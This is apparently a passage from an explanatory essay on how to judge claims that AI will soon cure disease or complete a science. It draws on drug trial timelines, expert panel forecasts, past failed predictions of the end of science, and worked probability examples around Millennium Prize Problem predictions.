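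A backlog of untested ideas can be useful if AI can pick out the better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and one in ten is right, so it makes one discovery a year. If AI gives it 100 ideas of the same average quality and it picks among them at random, it still makes one. If AI can also rank the ideas well enough that one in five of those tested is right, the laboratory makes two. The study didn't measure the quality of the untested ideas, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

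About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. This fits a study in *Nature* of 41 million papers, described in Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI probably didn't cause all of the threefold difference. Counting papers would be a poor way to measure how much AI has sped up science.

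### How AI-designed drugs are doing

As of October 2026, the FDA hadn't approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA should decide on in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI. People dispute whether the pill counts as AI-designed. Its makers used machine learning along with simulations of how molecules interact, and the head of the company that sells the simulation software says they didn't call it AI at the time.

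Rentosertib fits the label better. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein that nobody had linked to scarring, and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than at the start, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). This is encouraging because the disease normally gets worse, but the trial was small and short.

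The first patient in the Phase 3 trial took the drug in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and that its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. AI saved time at the beginning. According to OpenAI's report, Insilico went from finding a target to its first human trial in under 30 months. That is 2.7 years less than the 5.2 years assumed above, and would make the whole process 1.25 times as fast.

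Other projects have gone worse. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug didn't get past an early trial. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told Mint that his company had tried roughly 50 AI companies on its data and that none had produced a working drug. Drugmakers have a reason to play down a technology that might replace them, but Vertex would also have profited if one of the 50 had succeeded.

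These results are weak evidence about what an AGI could do. Years ago, companies used AI much weaker than today's to choose many of the drugs now in trials. The length of the trials is a better guide, because a smarter drug designer doesn't automatically make patients respond sooner.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in "~5-10 years". If he was counting from that date, and trials keep taking 8.3 years, even a cure that arrives at the end of the ten years has to enter human trials by mid-2028. Most of the cures would have to be nearly ready for trials already, so the forecast depends on much shorter trials. If the period starts only when powerful AI arrives, as in the 2024 essay, researchers have more time to prepare, but the trials still have to fit within the same 5-10 years.

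Hassabis has also suggested that AI could help cure all disease within about a decade. The cardiologist Eric Topol calls this unrealistic and warns against raising patients' hopes before there is clinical evidence, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يعالج الذكاء الاصطناعي جميع الأمراض خلال 10 سنوات؟*. Yet Topol studies medical uses of AI and considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", as The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports.

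### What forecasters expect for health

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members gave a median of 2050 for AGI, answered questions about health between June 16 and July 7, 2026. Panelists forecast what would happen assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario is extreme, with AI that does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the median expert's answers.

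| Measure | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| American life expectancy | 79 | 85 in 2100 | 95 in 2100 |

By these forecasts, rapid progress would save more than a million lives a year in 2050 and add ten years to American lives by 2100. These benefits are large, but much smaller than those Amodei describes. He expects AI to make nearly all natural infectious disease preventable or treatable within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, and thinks it could double the human lifespan to about 150.

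The life expectancy forecast is surprisingly close to the historical trend. Americans gained about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Under rapid AI progress, the experts expect them to gain 16 over the next 77 years, only 1.2 times as fast. This is partly because each further year is harder to gain, since curing an 80-year-old's cancer raises the average much less than saving a baby does. Even so, a panelist who took the scenario literally and accepted Amodei's argument should have given a much higher number.

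Many panelists doubted that new treatments would be the main way to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, citing poverty and weak health systems. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria, and daily pills keep people with HIV alive, yet 2.5 million people died of the three diseases in 2023. For many of those who died, the slowest step was the delivery of an existing drug, which comes after the 13.5 years.

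## How should a forecaster judge a claim that AI will soon complete a science?

Hassabis's prediction about disease is a completion claim, which is a claim that AI will soon answer all or nearly all of a science's open questions. These claims are often vaguer than the headlines about them. In April 2025 Hassabis told *60 Minutes* that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI". When the interviewer asked whether he meant an end to all disease, he answered, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not", according to Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years*. One listener could take that as a 20% chance and another as 70%.

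Sam Altman was even vaguer about physics. In a September 2024 essay quoted by Fortune (2024), he listed "the discovery of all of physics" among the triumphs that would "eventually become commonplace". He gave no date, and it's hard to see how discovering all of physics could become commonplace, since it can happen only once.

Amodei has made the most specific of these claims. In a video released on November 10, 2026, he said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

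Other statements sound similar but are much weaker. On December 1, 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's next models would help people "discover new science", and spoke of a "new renaissance" (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). This prediction could easily come true with most scientific questions still open.

### Four meanings of "complete"

Someone who says that AI will complete physics could mean any of the following.

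| Meaning | What it would take in physics | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves every problem on a fixed list | Answers to the ten questions physicists most want answered in 2026 | Any question that nobody put on the list |
| Scientists can predict every observation | A program that gives the right result for any experiment | The reason the program is right |
| People understand why | A theory that physicists can follow and use to explain what they see | Results too complicated to calculate |
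| No questions remain | Nothing left for a curious person to ask | Nothing |

Claims about a fixed list of problems are the easiest to check. Four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems are still open, but if AI solved them all next year, mathematics wouldn't be complete, because someone would still have to pose new problems. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, the interview in which he talked about ending disease, Hassabis said that AI couldn't yet come up with a new question or conjecture. The Algorithmic Bridge describes a scenario in which AI solves every problem people have ever posed, and people can't find new ones because the interesting ones are beyond them. Mathematics would then look finished from the outside, even though interesting problems remained.

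Hurricane forecasting shows that scientists can predict something without an explanation. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from decades of weather records and almost 5,000 past storms, and nobody programmed the physics of air into it. In the 2025 Atlantic season it predicted the paths of storms better than the leading physics-based models, but it doesn't explain why a storm should take the path it predicts. Meteorologists understand a good deal about hurricanes from other work, and they have had the equations for moving air since the 19th century. They still can't predict where a storm will be in a month, because small measurement errors grow too quickly. So a science could be complete, in the sense that scientists understand its subject, and still produce poor predictions.

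Some mathematicians have complained that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives an answer without an explanation. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Alpöge tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so knowing that it is true mainly lets them drop it as a condition from theorems that depended on it. Many had hoped that a proof would also show them something new about the primes. This one still might, once people have digested it, and Terence Tao points out that they can at least ask its human author.

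How much the missing explanation matters depends on what people want from the science. Surgeons began using general anesthetics in the 1840s, and patients were glad of them even though nobody knew how they worked. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would likewise be valuable even if nobody understood it. A proof that nobody understands is more disappointing, because many mathematicians want a proof mainly for the explanation.

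AI can't answer every question in mathematics, at least if answering a question means proving or disproving a statement from a fixed set of axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Mathematicians can add axioms to settle those statements, but the new set will leave others unsettled.

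Physicists have a different problem because they could never be sure they had finished. As Hontas Farmer writes in Science 2.0, a theory that agrees with all existing data still has to be tested against data that nobody has collected yet. General relativity accounted for Mercury's known orbit, but physicists also wanted it to predict something they hadn't yet observed. The theory implied that the Sun should bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory did, and observers checked this during an eclipse in 1919. A final theory of physics would pass every test like this, but a wrong theory could also pass every test tried so far.

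### Earlier predictions that were wrong

People were announcing the end of science long before AI existed. In the 18th century, the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange said of Newton's achievement that "we cannot find more than once a system of the world to establish" (quoted in Noahpinion), but Einstein established another in 1915 with his general theory of relativity.

At the opening of a laboratory in Chicago in 1894, the physicist Albert Michelson said that "it seems probable that most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established", though he began by warning that it is never safe to say physics has no more marvels in store. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and within about a decade physicists had also discovered radioactivity and the electron and developed the first quantum theory and special relativity. The blunter remark that there is nothing new to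 discover in physics is usually attributed to Lord Kelvin, but nobody has found it in his writings.

Stephen Hawking suggested in a 1980 lecture that physicists might have a complete theory, one that would describe all possible observations, "by the end of the century". In 1998 he said he had given this a 50-50 chance, and he offered the same odds for the following 20 years. Both periods ended without the theory, which isn't a terrible record, because two independent predictions at 50% will both fail a quarter of the time. Hawking gave up the idea of a final theory before the second period ended, partly because of Gödel's result.

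The science writer John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the great discoveries were probably over and that further research might bring only "incremental, diminishing returns". Two years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and nobody has yet explained why. But Horgan's prediction has held up better than Michelson's. Physicists have made many discoveries since 1996, but they haven't replaced relativity or quantum mechanics.

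Experts have also been too pessimistic. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released.

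OpenAI made a smaller mistake of the same kind. In November 2025 it expected AI to make small scientific discoveries in 2026 and major ones by 2028, according to Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025). Its own agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months later. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 senior people at the company had boasted that GPT-5 had solved several open mathematics problems, then deleted their posts when mathematicians pointed out that it had only found existing solutions in old papers. OpenAI's people exaggerated what their current model had done, while the company underestimated what its next ones would do, so a forecaster can't conclude from a speaker's exaggeration that the speaker's dates are too early.

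These examples can't provide a base rate, because most are famous for having failed. But they show why a claim's exact wording and odds matter. Michelson and Hawking both hedged, and people who quote them usually leave the hedges out.

### A prediction about a Millennium problem

One recent claim was precise enough to check. In January 2025 Hassabis said that Google DeepMind would have a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem within a year to a year and a half, so by about July 2026. Later press coverage suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes, which the company was working on with the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano.

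That year the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a similar question, about the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, gave 40% by 2030, about twice either median, along with 2% by 2027 and 80% by 2040. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

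Mayland first defined the claim's terms. AI would have "substantially assisted" if five specialists would agree that its part of the solution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. A problem would count as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute said so. Under its rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), a recognized outlet must have published the solution at least two years earlier, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute has sole discretion to judge that acceptance and doesn't have to explain its decision.

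The two-year rule almost settled the 2027 question, because a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025 and the institute would have had to approve it almost as soon as the two years were up. Mayland therefore lowered the forecast to 2%. The institute took seven years to approve the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved so far.

Mayland next looked for a base rate. One problem was solved in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes, and at that rate the chance of another solution within five years would be 18%. He rejected this estimate because the problems are much older than the prizes, about 100 years old on average. Seven problems open for about 100 years each give one solution in 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of a solution to one of the remaining six within five years is about 4%.

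He was unsure how much AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks should change this, because the Millennium problems require deep thought over very long periods. But he also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A problem that people had failed to solve for a century might not be that hard for a machine.

Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Mayland asked himself whether Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was a serious person or was exaggerating, and decided to give the statement a lot of weight. Finally, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, because DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and AI wasn't going to get worse.

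Hassabis's deadline passed without a solution. On August 26, Brown University (2026) described Gómez-Serrano as still using AI to look for fluid flows that break down. Thirteen days later, OpenAI announced that its agents had found one. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and in the same week they and Tristan Buckmaster solved a harder form of Navier–Stokes.

Taken literally, Hassabis's prediction was wrong, because it was about his own company. Traders on one small prediction market, Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, gave his team a 13% chance. But if his prediction is read as being about AI in general, it was only about two months early, far closer than almost anybody else's.

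Hassabis's prediction probably came true partly by luck. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that OpenAI's solution relied heavily on a strategy by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They work without computers, while most of their colleagues were using simulations to find candidate flows. If Hassabis was confident because of his own team's progress, the event he predicted happened mostly for another reason.

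### Did the panel get it wrong?

The panel's question is officially still open. OpenAI published its solution on its own website and says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. If a journal published a version in mid-2027, the Clay Mathematics Institute could consider it from mid-2029. If the institute then took as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, it would decide in 2034. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone but said only that the problem "may" have been resolved. The five specialists could also decide that people would have solved Navier–Stokes without AI, given how far Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already come.

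The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Official outcome by the end of 2030 | Mayland (40%) | Panel's experts (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| The problem counts as solved with AI's help | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| It doesn't | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The experts could therefore get the better score even though AI has already solved two of the problems. Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 will almost certainly look excellent.

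The fine print may explain part of the panel's low figure. A panelist who gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem by 2028, and the institute a 40% chance of then confirming it by the end of 2030, should have answered 20%. But the fine print matters much less for 2040, for which the median expert gave only 60% and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These panelists must have doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem even by the mid-2030s, but it did so in little more than a year. They badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, whatever the official result turns out to be.

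### Working through a completion claim

A forecaster can judge larger claims, such as the claim that AI will cure all disease, in much the same way as Mayland judged this one. "All disease" is too vague to forecast, so the forecaster could instead ask whether, by the end of 2040, regulators will have approved a treatment that cures or fully controls each of the 100 diseases that kill the most people today. This goal is much easier to achieve than what Hassabis described, because it ignores rare diseases and doesn't require anyone to understand why the treatments work.

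The forecaster then looks for the slowest step. For new drugs this is usually the clinical trial, and at the current median of 8.3 years, the last treatment on the list would have to enter trials by September 2032. Mayland used the same reasoning to forecast the growth of driverless taxis, which made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. He thinks AI's abilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, as companies deal with regulations city by city. Assuming the share would roughly double every year, he forecast 2.2% for 2027, while the median expert on the panel forecast 7.3%.

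The forecaster then needs a base rate. American campaigners hoped in 1969 to cure cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976, and people still die of it. A more useful figure is how quickly medicine has been getting through the list. It dealt with hepatitis C about a decade ago, when new pills began curing more than 90% of patients. Suppose medicine manages this for two of the 100 diseases every decade, and 98 are left. Finishing by 2040 would take seven a year, 35 times the current rate. If AI made medicine ten times as fast, as Amodei expects for biology, it would get through only 28 of them by then. One new method could treat many diseases at once, which is the best reason to think the past rate could be a poor guide.

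The record is worse for claims about physics. According to Rzeczpospolita, Peter Woit says he has looked at thousands of papers making claims about quantum gravity like the one OpenAI's physicist made in November, and that none has been confirmed. If he means 2,000 papers, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 2,002 chance of being confirmed. This record probably reflects the lack of experiments as much as the quality of the papers, since nobody could have confirmed a correct theory either.

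Next, a forecaster can check the speaker's record, preferably on the same kind of claim. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins, and he was nearly right about the Millennium problem. His record on drugs is worse. In January 2025 he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, would have a drug in human trials by the end of that year. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Isomorphic's cancer drugs were still in preclinical tests and that the company now hoped to start human trials by the end of 2026. Year-long delays are common in drug development, but this one came at the beginning of a process that Hassabis expects to finish for every disease within about a decade.

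Musk has a poor record of predicting AI timelines. In December 2024 he wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. AI had not done so by then under any of the stricter definitions of AGI.

A forecaster should also consider what the speaker stands to gain. Amodei made his November claim in a video for investors, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of new shares, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. That doesn't make the claim false, and he had been making similar claims since 2024. But a chief executive about to sell shares would probably make such a claim whether or not it was true, so his statement shouldn't change a forecast much.

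The last step is to combine these judgments. Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. If it does, the chance of finishing the list by 2040 is 10%, which allows for AI that soon becomes far better than the best human scientists. If it doesn't, the chance is 1%. The total is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

The table shows how this changes with other inputs.

| AGI by 2030 | List finished by 2040 if AGI comes by 2030 | List finished by 2040 if it doesn't | Total |
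|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 40% | 30% | 1% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

Even a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 gets only 10%. To agree with Amodei, they would also have to think that AGI could finish the list quickly, which depends more on trials and biology than on AI. The 1% also needs care, because it has to cover cases where AGI arrives in 2031 or 2032 and still has time to do a lot of the work.

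### Why these claims aren't evidence for early AGI

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AI to end disease within a decade largely because he expects AGI, so his prediction is little independent evidence that AGI is close. In the 2025 *60 Minutes* interview he also predicted AGI within five to ten years, and Fortune (2025) reports that he sees AGI as the driving force behind the "golden era" he hopes for. His plan for DeepMind has long been to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Altman's prediction about physics likewise assumed "nearly-limitless intelligence".

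Suppose the forecaster from the example hears Hassabis's claim about disease and raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 60%. This raises the chance of finishing the list from 4.6% to 6.4%, which makes the claim about disease look more plausible, so the forecaster might raise the chance of AGI again. The forecaster has no new evidence for either increase, because the claim about disease is Hassabis's AGI forecast restated as a forecast about medicine.

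The claim is weak evidence if company leaders would be almost as likely to make it whether or not AGI is near. Suppose the probability that they would make it is 90% if AGI arrives by 2030 and 85% if it doesn't. The Bayes factor is then 1.06, which raises a 40% forecast of AGI by 2030 to 41%. A forecaster who has already taken account of Hassabis's AGI dates should leave the forecast at 40%.

The definition of AGI can also make the claim circular. In September 2025 Altman discussed with the physicist David Deutsch whether solving quantum gravity would show that an AI was a true AGI, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. It might be a good test, but anyone who adopts it as the definition can no longer treat "AGI will solve quantum gravity" as a prediction, because an AI that failed wouldn't count as AGI.

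An actual result would be stronger evidence than a claim. In the example, finishing the list is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, so someone who learned only that medicine had finished it by 2040 should be 87% confident that AGI had come by 2030. Smaller results could provide evidence much sooner. About a third of drugs pass Phase 2 trials. If Isomorphic's drugs were no better than average, the chance of at least eight of its first ten passing would be about 0.3%. Eight passes would therefore be strong evidence that AI had become good at choosing and designing drugs, and some evidence about AGI, regardless of how confident Hassabis had sounded.
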